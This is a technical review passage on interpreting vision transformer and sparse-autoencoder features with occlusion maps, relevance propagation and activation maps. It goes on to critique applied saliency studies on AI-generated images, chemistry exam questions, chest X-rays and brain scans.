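| Patch covered | Activations at tokens 1 to 4 | Drop at token 1 | Drop in the maximum | Drop in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4, 3, 1, 0 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 0, 3, 1, 0 | 4 | 1 | 1.00 |
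| 2 | 4, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patch 1 ranks first in the map for token 1, while patch 3 ranks first in the other two maps. Patch 2 appears only in the map of the mean.

The drop of 4 for patch 1 is hard to interpret because token 1 started as patch 1 and keeps much of that patch's information through the layers. Blacking out the patch is therefore likely to change almost any feature at that token, whether the feature detects something in the patch or only depends on the token belonging to a recognisable scene. A researcher can check whether unrelated features at the same token fall just as far, and can also fill the patch with pieces of other photographs. If the feature stays active with many different fillings, the patch's original content did not drive it.

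Tracking a feature's maximum activation across all tokens avoids relying on a token that the mask has just covered, but the maximum can move to another token. If token 1 has the highest activation and token 2's is 1 lower, covering patch 1 lowers the maximum by only 1, and patch 2 seems irrelevant as long as token 1 is active. The mean includes every loss, but many small losses can outweigh a large one. For example, a loss of 0.05 at each of 150 tokens lowers the mean more than a loss of 6 at one token. The mean therefore suits textures better than small objects.

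Dropping the fixed token along with its patch leaves no activation to record. Dropping any one token also means that the mean covers 195 tokens instead of 196, so it rises slightly if the feature was inactive at the dropped token. Using the sum avoids this increase.

The full table of drops contains more information than any of the three maps. In the example, covering each of the four patches lowers the activation at its own token by 4, 3, 1 and 0, a total of 8. Covering patch 3 also lowers the activation at two other tokens by 3 each. So 6 of the 14 units of drop, or 43%, come from a patch affecting the feature at other tokens. This share could automatically measure how much a feature depends on distant patches, although it would miss redundant ones.

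Features of the class token are simpler to map because each has only one activation to track. The class token also doesn't correspond to any image patch, so a mask can't remove the activation just by covering the token's own location.

### How thresholds distort the drop

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a feature's value after ReLU doesn't show how far below zero a mask pushed it. If the value before ReLU is 0.5 and three masks lower it by 0.4, 0.6 and 3.0, the drops measured after ReLU are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. The last two masks look equally important, although the third lowered the value before ReLU five times as much as the second. Measuring the drop before ReLU avoids this problem, much as using logits avoids the saturation of probabilities.

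Some autoencoders, such as those that Kim, Kim and colleagues trained, apply a stricter rule that keeps only the $k$ largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. Suppose $k$ is 32, and the chosen feature is in 32nd place with 0.51, just ahead of another with 0.50. A mask that lowers the chosen feature to 0.49 causes it to be set to zero, so the recorded drop is 0.51 instead of 0.02. A mask could also remove the feature without weakening it, by raising the next feature above 0.51. Here too, the value before the cut-off is the better target.

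Thresholds can also make a map blank. To describe a whole image, Lim and colleagues count the patches where a feature's activation exceeds a small positive number. This works for listing the features present in an image, but a map that measures how much masking lowers the count could miss a large effect. If covering a region lowers a feature's activation from 2 to 1 at 40 patches, the count stays at 40 and the map shows no drop. If the activations had been just above the threshold, a tiny decrease would have brought the count from 40 to zero.

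### Reading a feature from where it is active

Many researchers look at the images in which a feature is most active, highlight the active patches and name the feature after what they see there, without masking any part of the image.

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) gave early support for this practice in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, where they mapped the activations of single neurons in the layers that process each token separately. One neuron in the fifth layer of ViT-B/16 seemed to respond to gravel. In a photograph of a lizard on a pebbly road, it was active on almost all the rocky patches and inactive on the lizard. They found that such maps behaved like saliency maps even in fairly deep layers, although every token could have received information from the whole image.

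The last layer was an exception. A neuron there that responded to shopping carts was about equally active across the whole image. When Ghiasi and colleagues applied the model's classification layer to single patch tokens instead of the class token, ImageNet accuracy averaged 75.75% across the patches, compared with 84.20% normally. Nearly every token in the last layer contains enough information to classify the image, so the location of an activation there is weak evidence of which part of the image caused it.

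Lim and colleagues use the activation map as a soft mask, multiplying each patch by the feature's activation there. The same feature highlighted the hen in two pictures of different styles. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, also interpret features from highlighted patches. One CLIP feature was active on car accidents, plane crashes, cartoons of crashes and damaged metal.

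Unlike a sliding mask, an activation map takes only one run of the model, needs no fill and shows exactly where the activation is. It is misleading only when a researcher assumes that the part of the image where the activation appears is also what caused it. The gravel and hen examples suggest that this is often true, but those examples were selected.

Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested on a large scale the related assumption that patch tokens on an object score higher for the correct class than tokens on the background. They scored each token with the model's own classification layer or, for models like CLIP, by its similarity to a caption naming the class. Object tokens had the higher average score in 98.4% of images for a standard ViT-B/16 but in 4.3% for CLIP-L/14. The share was 92.2% for DeiT-B and 1.4% for the smaller DeiT-S, so even models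 from one family can behave in opposite ways.

They also constructed a simple classification task that a one-layer transformer can solve perfectly with many different sets of weights. Some sets give the object's tokens higher scores than the background's, and others do the reverse. These results concern class scores, not sparse-autoencoder features, and many CLIP features appear to be active on the matching object. But a transformer can perform well without keeping information about an object at the object's location, so researchers have to check this for each model.

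### Causal Feature Explanation

The alternative is to ask which patches of the input drive the activation. Han and colleagues developed a method for this in September 2025 and called it Causal Feature Explanation. They define the effective receptive field of a feature in one image as a map that gives every input patch a score for its contribution to the activation. The method has four steps:

1. Run the image through the transformer and the autoencoder, and find the token where the feature is most active.
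2. Take the feature's activation at that token as the quantity to explain.
3. Use AttnLRP, the version of relevance propagation for transformers, to distribute this quantity backwards through the autoencoder's encoder and the transformer's layers.
4. Display the share that arrives at each input patch.

The experiments used CLIP ViT-L/14, a larger model with 14-pixel patches. Han and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each layer on 500 million patches from ImageNet.

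The main example is a feature the researchers named "Despair". In one image, it was most active at a patch of background floor with no obvious connection to despair, but its effective receptive field highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. Another feature looked like a detector for open mouths, but its effective receptive field showed that it also depended on the eyes and nose, so the researchers interpreted it as a roaring face.

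To find out how common such mismatches are, they inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. They marked a feature as non-local if its most active patches didn't match its effective receptive field. Non-local features were rare before layer 9, and the few they found there belonged to the class token. The share of non-local features peaked at about 14% in layer 22.

Most features, even in layer 22, were therefore active roughly where their evidence was, which supports reading activation maps as a first step. If the 100 features were a random sample, the true share of non-local features could be anywhere from about 9% to 22%. But they were the first 100, and they came from Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn features at several levels of detail. In some versions of that design, the lowest-numbered features are the broadest, so these 100 may not be representative. Han and colleagues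 acknowledge that judging the match by hand is subjective. The judgment also depends on the AttnLRP map being correct, since an error in that map could make a local feature look non-local.

Insertion tests on the maps started from a blank image and measured how quickly the feature's activation recovered. The tests compared AttnLRP with ordinary gradients, integrated gradients (which add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one), KernelSHAP, and a baseline that added the most active patches first. AttnLRP recovered the activation fastest. It also helped modestly with local features.

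In the test, active patches often failed to restore a feature's activation, which supports the claim that they are not always the ones that drive the feature. But the test shows only which patches are enough to restore the feature on an otherwise blank canvas, and those patches can be unnecessary in the full image. The paper also treats the activation as one number per image without specifying whether it is the activation at the original token or the highest activation anywhere in the image, which can differ.

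The comparison did not include a plain sliding mask. KernelSHAP is the closest method, but it hides many patches at once and converges slowly, as Covert and colleagues found. It may therefore have done worse than AttnLRP because it used too few samples, and its result is weak evidence of how a sliding mask would have performed.

The same group extended the work in May 2026 in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026). They renamed the method Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation and now describe its maps as attributional rather than causal evidence. The new description is justified because relevance propagation never alters the image and therefore can't show what would have happened without the pills. AttnLRP again did best in the insertion tests, with integrated gradients close behind.

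A sliding mask alters the image, so it could directly test the account of the "Despair" feature. Han and colleagues write that the spilled pills drive the feature, but also that it needs both the pills and a frowning face. If both are necessary, covering either one should remove most of the activation at the floor token, whereas covering the face should change little if the pills alone are enough.

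*SALVE* (2025) traces sparse-autoencoder features of ViT-B/16 with gradients. Its maps highlight the church for a feature dominant in church photographs, and the dog for one dominant in pictures of springer spaniels. The maps are plausible, but an activation map might have highlighted the same regions, so the examples don't show which method is more faithful.

### Background tokens and registers

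"Despair" is active on the floor because the token there has taken in information from elsewhere. Darcet and colleagues found a more systematic version of this in DINOv2, a family of transformers trained without labels. According to the summary of that work in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026), about 2% of the patch tokens have unusually long vectors. These tokens tend to lie in uninformative parts of the background, and the hypothesis is that the model uses them to store information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues added register tokens, which belong to no patch and give the model somewhere else to store this information. The long vectors became rarer and the feature maps smoother.

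A feature that is active at such a token can produce a misleading occlusion map. Suppose the model stores "there is a dog in this image" at a patch of plain sky. Covering that patch may lead the model to store the same information at another patch of sky. The feature's activation at the original token then drops to zero, and the map marks the sky as important, although the feature's maximum activation over all tokens hardly changes. Comparing the map for the original token with the map for the maximum would reveal the problem. A researcher can also check whether the active token's vector is much longer than the others, or repeat the analysis on a version of the model with registers.

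Researchers have not settled what these tokens contain. Varma and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on the register tokens and on the longest patch tokens of the small DINOv2 model. Features from the registers mostly matched high-level concepts, while those from the long patch tokens mostly matched textures and background structure, which fits poorly with the idea that long tokens store a summary of the image. However, earlier work had reported the unusual tokens in the larger DINOv2 models, and Varma and colleagues chose the longest 2.37% of tokens, a group that exists in any model. They may therefore have studied a different kind of token.

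Varma and colleagues also switched off the five most active features in each group. This reduced the similarity between the original and the altered representation by 48.17% for registers and 0.31% for long patch tokens. But switching off the five least active register features reduced it by almost as much, 47.05%, so the drop doesn't show that the top features in particular mattered. They attribute the drop to a general failure once the registers are disturbed too much.

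Registers do not remove the wider problem. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) found the patch token most similar to the class token in each image and checked whether it lay inside the object's bounding box. It did in 42.7% of images for a standard transformer, 41.5% for one with registers and 68.4% for a ResNet.

In a ViT-B/16, masking the half of the input image's patches whose tokens most resembled the class token hardly changed accuracy, and in some cases raised it slightly. Masking the least similar patches reduced accuracy sharply. The pixels under the background tokens were therefore not necessary for producing the model's summary of the image, even though those tokens resembled it. Without the masking test, an activation map would have highlighted the wrong part of the photograph.

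Järve and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on class tokens because global information can leak into patch tokens. Each feature then clearly describes the whole image, but it has no activation map, so finding which region drives it requires masking or another tracing method.

### Experiments that mask the input to a feature

None of these studies slides a plain square over an image to explain a sparse-autoencoder feature of a vision transformer. Trędowicz and colleagues come close, but they search for one soft mask per image that preserves the transformer's whole class-token vector, not a single feature. *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image-Neural Latent Representation Alignment* (2026) moves a mask with soft, Gaussian edges across images to find what drives an image model's internal feature maps, which the study had aligned with recordings from the visual cortex. The soft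 edges are meant to avoid sharp boundaries, which would also make sense when mapping transformer features.

The closest experiment on sparse-autoencoder features is in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026), which used ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. Sharma trained the network to recognise aircraft and picked eight features that seemed to detect parts such as landing gear and fuselage windows. For each feature, Sharma took the 50 patches where it was most active and blurred the image region at the active cell of the network's 7 by 7 grid, then the 3 by 3 block of cells around it. Randomly chosen regions of the same image served as controls.

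| Region blurred | Drop in feature activation | Drop in the correct class's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Active cell | 0.310 | 0.478 |
| Random cell | 0.033 | 0.080 |
| 3 by 3 block around the active cell | 1.578 | 4.503 |
| 3 by 3 block around a random cell | 0.286 | 1.074 |

Blurring the active cell had about nine times the effect of blurring a random one, so for these features the active location contained some of the evidence. Blurring the larger block had five times the effect of blurring the active cell alone, which suggests that much of the evidence lay around that cell. The effect measured in the control for the larger block is probably too high. When the active cell is away from the border, the 3 by 3 blocks centered on 8 of the other 48 cells include it, so unless Sharma excluded those positions, some of the random blocks blurred the active cell too.

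The experiment tests only the neighbourhood of the active cell, so it would not find a feature like "Despair", whose evidence lies elsewhere. A sliding mask could find such a feature because it covers every position in turn. Random controls would then be unnecessary, since the map already contains the drops for all the other regions.

The mask's position needs extra care when mapping features in a transformer's early layers. Kim, Kim and colleagues found a first-layer feature that responds to an L-shaped corner within one patch, but not to the same corner split across several patches. If a square mask is off the patch grid, each of its four corners falls inside a patch and could activate such a feature, which would show up as a negative drop. Aligning the mask with the grid avoids this, because the mask's edges then run between patches and no patch contains one of its corners.

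### Evidence in several places

A feature may depend on two regions that are far apart. If it needs both, as the "Despair" feature may need the pills and the frowning face, the map highlights both. If either region is enough, covering only one may barely change the activation, so the map can be blank, as it can for a class score. The researcher then has to cover both regions at once. The effective receptive field and the activation map can suggest which pairs to try.

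A local mask also leaves the rest of the scene in view. If a feature for boats is active on a boat in a harbour, for example, covering the boat's cabin may have little effect because the hull, masts and water are still visible. This doesn't show that the cabin is irrelevant to the feature. A larger mask may help, as may pasting the cabin into an unrelated photograph. If the feature becomes active there, the cabin is sufficient by itself; otherwise, the feature probably depends on the surroundings as well.

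The autoencoder can also make a map misleading by splitting one visual concept among several features. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) attributes this to the training objective, which treats each patch separately even though neighbouring patches depend on one another. Covering part of a dog might switch a token from a feature for "dog's head" to a closely related one. The map for the first feature would then show a large drop although the model still represents the dog's head. Tracking similar features together, for instance by adding up their activations, would show whether the model lost the concept or only represented it with a different feature.

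### Features without a location

Some features describe the image as a whole. Kim, Han and Kwak found a class-token feature, which they called "Green Image", that combines evidence from green areas across the scene. A one-patch mask removes about 0.5% of an entirely green picture, so every drop in activation would be small and about the same size. Rescaling the map for display would make slight differences look like a meaningful pattern, so the researcher should report the largest drop as a fraction of the original activation. If no mask lowers the activation by more than a few per cent, changing the whole image, such as by turning it grey or shifting its colours, is a better test.

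Lim and colleagues found features whose top images shared a style but not a subject. Sliding masks are also hard to use on these features, because covering part of a drawing leaves its style visible in the rest. Comparing the same subject as a drawing and as a photograph would test such a feature directly.

A feature that responds to a number is even harder to identify from a map. In layer 22 of CLIP, Kim, Han and Kwak found a feature they named "Three". Its effective receptive field covered three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. If the feature responds to the number of objects, covering any one of three balls should lower its activation, while covering one of four might raise it because three remain. A map of either image would highlight the balls but would not show that the feature responds to their number. Comparing its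 activation on otherwise similar pictures of two, three and four objects would show this.

Kim, Kim and colleagues found position features in early layers, which are active at particular rows, columns or patches whatever the image shows. Position embeddings drive these features, and a mask changes the pixels but not the embeddings, so the occlusion map should be nearly blank even though the feature is fully active. To identify a position feature, a researcher can average its activation map over many images, or shift a photograph sideways and see whether the active area moves with the content.

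### What it was about the region

Even a correct map shows only where the evidence is. Kim, Han and Kwak describe a feature in layer 20 whose effective receptive field falls on knights' armour. The feature might respond to shiny metal, the shape of a helmet or the idea of a knight, and covering the armour removes all three. To separate them, a researcher can change one property at a time, for example by recolouring the armour so it no longer looks like metal, or test the feature on a steel pan.

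Stevens and colleagues show how comparing a feature's responses across images can settle its interpretation. One CLIP feature was active on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana. It was inactive on Machu Picchu and the Argentinian flag, which makes "Brazil" a better name for it than "South America". In DINOv2, the closest feature also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps. Sliding a mask over the Brazilian pictures could have shown which regions activated each feature without revealing this difference.

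Researchers also change features directly to learn what the model does with them. They encode a token's vector, raise or lower one feature, decode the result and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. They then run the rest of the model and compare the outputs. This tests how a feature affects the output, while a sliding mask tests which parts of the image activate the feature, so neither method can replace the other. In Sharma's experiment, blurring the block around the active cell lowered the correct class's logit by 4.503, but switching off the feature that had pointed to that block lowered it by only 0.098, even though the feature was switched off everywhere in the grid.

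## Applied studies: what researchers have concluded from the maps

### Which pictures look real

Re Depaolini and Hasson wanted to know whether saliency maps could show what makes an AI-generated picture look authentic to people. They used images that 25 people had rated for authenticity and quality, and dropped categories such as illustrations that were never meant to look real, which left 1,367 images. Six pretrained networks, all convolutional rather than vision transformers, turned each image into a vector, and a small added network learned to predict the average authenticity rating from it. The researchers kept the pretrained networks fixed and trained the small network ten times for each, with new starting weights and a new split of the images each time.

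| Network | Correlation with authenticity ratings | Correlation after removing the effect of quality | Correlation of Grad-CAM maps between trainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Barlow Twins (a ResNet trained without labels) | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

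People disagree about authenticity, so even a perfect model could reach a correlation of only about 0.82 with the average ratings. The best networks came fairly close. But authenticity and quality ratings correlated at 0.84, and the two VGG networks predicted authenticity almost entirely by tracking quality.

Maps from repeated trainings of the same network were usually similar with both Grad-CAM and LIME. Between different networks, agreement was moderate for Grad-CAM maps and low for LIME maps. It was close to zero for maps averaged over the three mask sizes described earlier, except between the two VGG networks, whose maps had a correlation of 0.35. Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that a network's success in predicting human judgments doesn't determine its explanation, so a map from any one network is weak evidence about the cues people use.

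That conclusion would hold even if every map were faithful, because two networks can rely on different parts of the same picture. It is less certain that these networks did, because the masking maps lack a baseline. Masking was too slow to compare maps between trainings of the same network, so the comparison between networks used masking maps from a single training of each network, but Grad-CAM maps averaged over ten. If masking maps differ between two trainings of one network, a correlation near zero between networks is little evidence that the networks rely on different parts of the picture. Re Depaolini and Hasson also suggest that masking maps may agree less because they are less smooth.

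A coarser stride would make the missing baseline practical to compute. Moving the masks 16 pixels at a time instead of one would cut the time for all 60 trained models from around two hours per image to about half a minute.

The networks also must have made partly different errors despite their similar scores, because averaging the predictions of all 60 models raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.73, compared with 0.64 for the best single design in that experiment. A stricter test would compare maps only for images on which the networks make nearly the same prediction.

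### Chemistry Olympiad questions

Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams*, tested 40 models that accept both images and text on 473 multiple-choice questions from local and national exams of the US National Chemistry Olympiad. Each question included an image, such as a chart or a molecular structure. Telling a model to reason step by step before answering often helped, raising GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on the local questions from 48.3% to 74.6%.

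To find out how step-by-step reasoning changed the model's use of images, Cui and colleagues slid a black 56-pixel square across each image at a stride of 28 pixels and recorded the drop in the log-probability of the chosen answer at each position. They summarised each question by the largest absolute drop. They compared only questions that the model answered correctly both directly and with step-by-step reasoning.

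When the model answered directly, masking had large, sharply peaked effects. Cui and colleagues infer that the model relies more evenly on several relevant regions when it reasons step by step, and that reasoning fundamentally restructures how it processes visual evidence. The measurements support only the narrower claim that the most influential black square tended to change the log-probability more when the model answered directly than when it reasoned step by step.

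Higher confidence alone could produce this difference. On the local questions, step-by-step reasoning raised the average log-probability of the chosen answer from −0.310 to −0.072, which corresponds to probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.93. If a mask lowered the log-odds by 1 in both cases, the log-probability would fall by 0.38 for the direct answer but by only 0.11 after reasoning. Repeating the analysis with log-odds would remove this effect.

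The result also depends on what happens to the written reasoning when the image is masked, which the paper does not explain. If the model keeps the text it wrote while the whole image was visible, that text may already describe the molecule, in which case masking the molecule will hardly affect the final answer. If the model writes new reasoning for every masked image, the drop also includes the effect of any change in the text. The paper also doesn't name the model used to make the maps, so readers can't tie them to a particular image encoder.

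The maximum drop doesn't measure how evenly a model relies on different regions. It is 0.1 whether ten squares each cause a drop of 0.1 or only one does and the others cause none. The evidence for broader use of the image therefore comes mainly from one illustrated question about the three-dimensional arrangement of a molecule, for which the maps display only the 15 most influential squares. The model got that question wrong when it answered directly, so the numerical comparison doesn't include it.

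Taking the maximum over many positions can also exaggerate reliance on the image. The average image from the national exams measures 1,077 by 663 pixels, which gives the mask about 870 positions if the image isn't resized. If no region mattered and the drops were independent random variation around zero, the largest absolute drop would still typically be about 3.4 standard deviations, compared with 2.7 for an image with 100 positions. Overlap between neighbouring masks reduces this effect, but larger images would still tend to get higher scores.

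Because the summary uses absolute values, the highest score may also come from a square that made the chosen answer more likely. A black square stands out on a white exam page and could itself change the output. Placing the same square on blank parts of the page would give a baseline.

A small maximum is ambiguous too, because the model may not need the image. Cui and colleagues tested this by removing the image. On the national questions, accuracy fell by 41.3 percentage points for o4-mini but by 15.6 for GPT-4.1-mini. On the local questions, accuracy rose by 2.4 points for the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A nearly blank map is correct for a particular question if removing the whole image hardly changes the answer. If removing the image does change the answer but covering any single square has little effect, the evidence is probably redundant or spread over a large area.

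### Chest X-rays with marked findings

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested models that answer questions about chest X-rays and found that one of them, LLaVA-RAD, barely used the image. It gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, and covering patches of the X-ray had almost no effect on its answers. The model may have given a default answer to each type of question, so these results don't show that the question revealed the diagnosis.

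Of the models compared, LLaVA-RAD had the highest rank correlation between its attention map and its masking map, at 0.137. Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that this does not show its attention was the most faithful, because the model hardly used the image and the correlation therefore compares two very weak signals.

Researchers tested MedGemma-4B, which does use the image, by covering the patches of a 16 by 16 grid with grey one at a time and recording how much the model's preference for its answer fell. The boxes that radiologists had drawn around the findings contained 14.8% of the masking map's total and 8.7% of the attention map's, and the rank correlation between the two maps was −0.098. These results support the claim that attention is a poor guide to which single patch affects the answer. They are weaker evidence about which parts of the image the model uses overall, because an enlarged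 heart covers many patches and masking one may make little difference.

A test on another model, CheXagent, avoids this problem. Sadanandan and Behzadan covered the radiologist's whole box, then a random region of the same size to measure the effect of the mask itself. On one dataset, covering the box reduced the preference for the answer by only 0.038 more than covering the random region, too little to distinguish from zero. On another, the difference was 0.568 with a grey fill and 0.692 with blur. The content of the box therefore affected the answer on the second dataset, and the grey fill is unlikely to explain the result because the difference also appeared with blur.

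A radiologist's box shows where the finding is, but the model's evidence may be elsewhere in the image. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes a question only if the model answered it correctly, changed its answer when an image editor removed the finding from the box, and kept its answer when the editor changed the background instead. This left 1,880 questions with direct answers, across six models.

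They then turned each saliency map into a box and compared it with the verified one. Of the 11 existing methods, occlusion had the highest precision (the share of its box that lay inside the verified region) on all three datasets. The table compares occlusion with a gradient-based attention method whose boxes covered nearly the whole image, so that method's precision is roughly what a map could get without locating anything.

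| Dataset | Precision of a nearly whole-image box | Precision of occlusion | Share of the verified region that occlusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImaGenome | 39% | 60% | 37% |
| PadChest-GR | 23% | 44% | 41% |
| VinDr-CXR | 8% | 22% | 44% |

Occlusion located some of the evidence but missed more than half of the region on every dataset. The selection of questions probably improved its results, because the test excluded questions whose answers stayed the same when the finding was removed. This leaves out many cases in which another part of the X-ray could also support the answer, which are the cases where a sliding mask is most likely to fail.

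### Brain scans and the expected location

Durand de Gevigney, Nicastro and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fusion and Transfer Learning for the Detection of Degenerative Parkinsonisms*, applied a sliding mask to a vision transformer for three-dimensional brain scans. The scans show dopamine transporters, which people with Parkinson's disease lose in the striatum, often starting in a part called the putamen. The full model combined the scan with the patient's age and numerical measurements of the striatum. Its accuracy was 95.5% on a public set of 664 cases.

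Durand de Gevigney and colleagues used occlusion maps that show the absolute change in the prediction. From a few examples, they conclude that the model consistently focuses on the striatum, especially the putamen, and they call this reassuring. The maps support the claim that masking this area changed the prediction in those cases. But the researchers had already aligned the scans to a standard brain and cropped them around the striatum, so the model had little else to use.

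Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, shows that a correct location can prove little when anatomy is predictable. For enlarged hearts, a box in a fixed position, with only its size taken from the model's saliency map, achieved a perfect localisation score. A similar control for the brain scans would test whether each map matches the patient's own abnormality better than the average map from other patients does. Only a better match would show that the map contained information specific to that scan.

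The paper does not report the fill or the mask size. The fill matters because doctors diagnose the disease from missing signal in the striatum, so a dark mask over a healthy putamen could look like disease. If the mask was dark, a large change in a healthy scan could mean that the mask added evidence of disease, and the absolute value would hide the direction of the change.

*Sky Monitor AI* (2026) reports a similar problem with photographs of the night sky, where grey masks resemble cloud. The study instead blurred each 32-pixel square, which removed the stars but kept the brightness and colour. When its convolutional network made confident predictions, no single blurred square changed the probability by more than 0.006, and the paper concludes that such predictions are holistic. Saturation could also explain the small changes, because a fall from 0.9999 to 0.9939 is only 0.006 in probability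 but 4.1 in log-odds.

The numerical measurements in the brain-scan study create the same ambiguity as the question text in the chemistry study. They describe the putamen, so the model still has information about it when the mask covers it in the image. A simple model that used only these measurements and the patient's age reached 94.9% accuracy on the public scans. The drops may therefore understate how useful the image is. Durand de Gevigney and colleagues also trained a version that used only the scans, which reached 95.8% accuracy. Maps of that version would avoid this problem.

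Researchers expect saliency maps to build clinicians' trust, but a map can highlight the right place even when the diagnosis is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measured how strongly LIME and SHAP maps for a ViT-B/16 concentrated on the chest. They tested whether that concentration distinguished correct from false reports of disease, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.470 to 0.544 across three sites, while the model's confidence scored 0.660 at the training hospital. They did not test sliding masks, but their method would work for occlusion maps too.

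*Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) used an image generator to paint over lesions that software had detected in photographs of the retina. The predictions of RETFound, a pretrained model for such images, changed little. The paper does not conclude that RETFound ignores lesions, because the software may have missed some and the surrounding tissue may still have contained related evidence.
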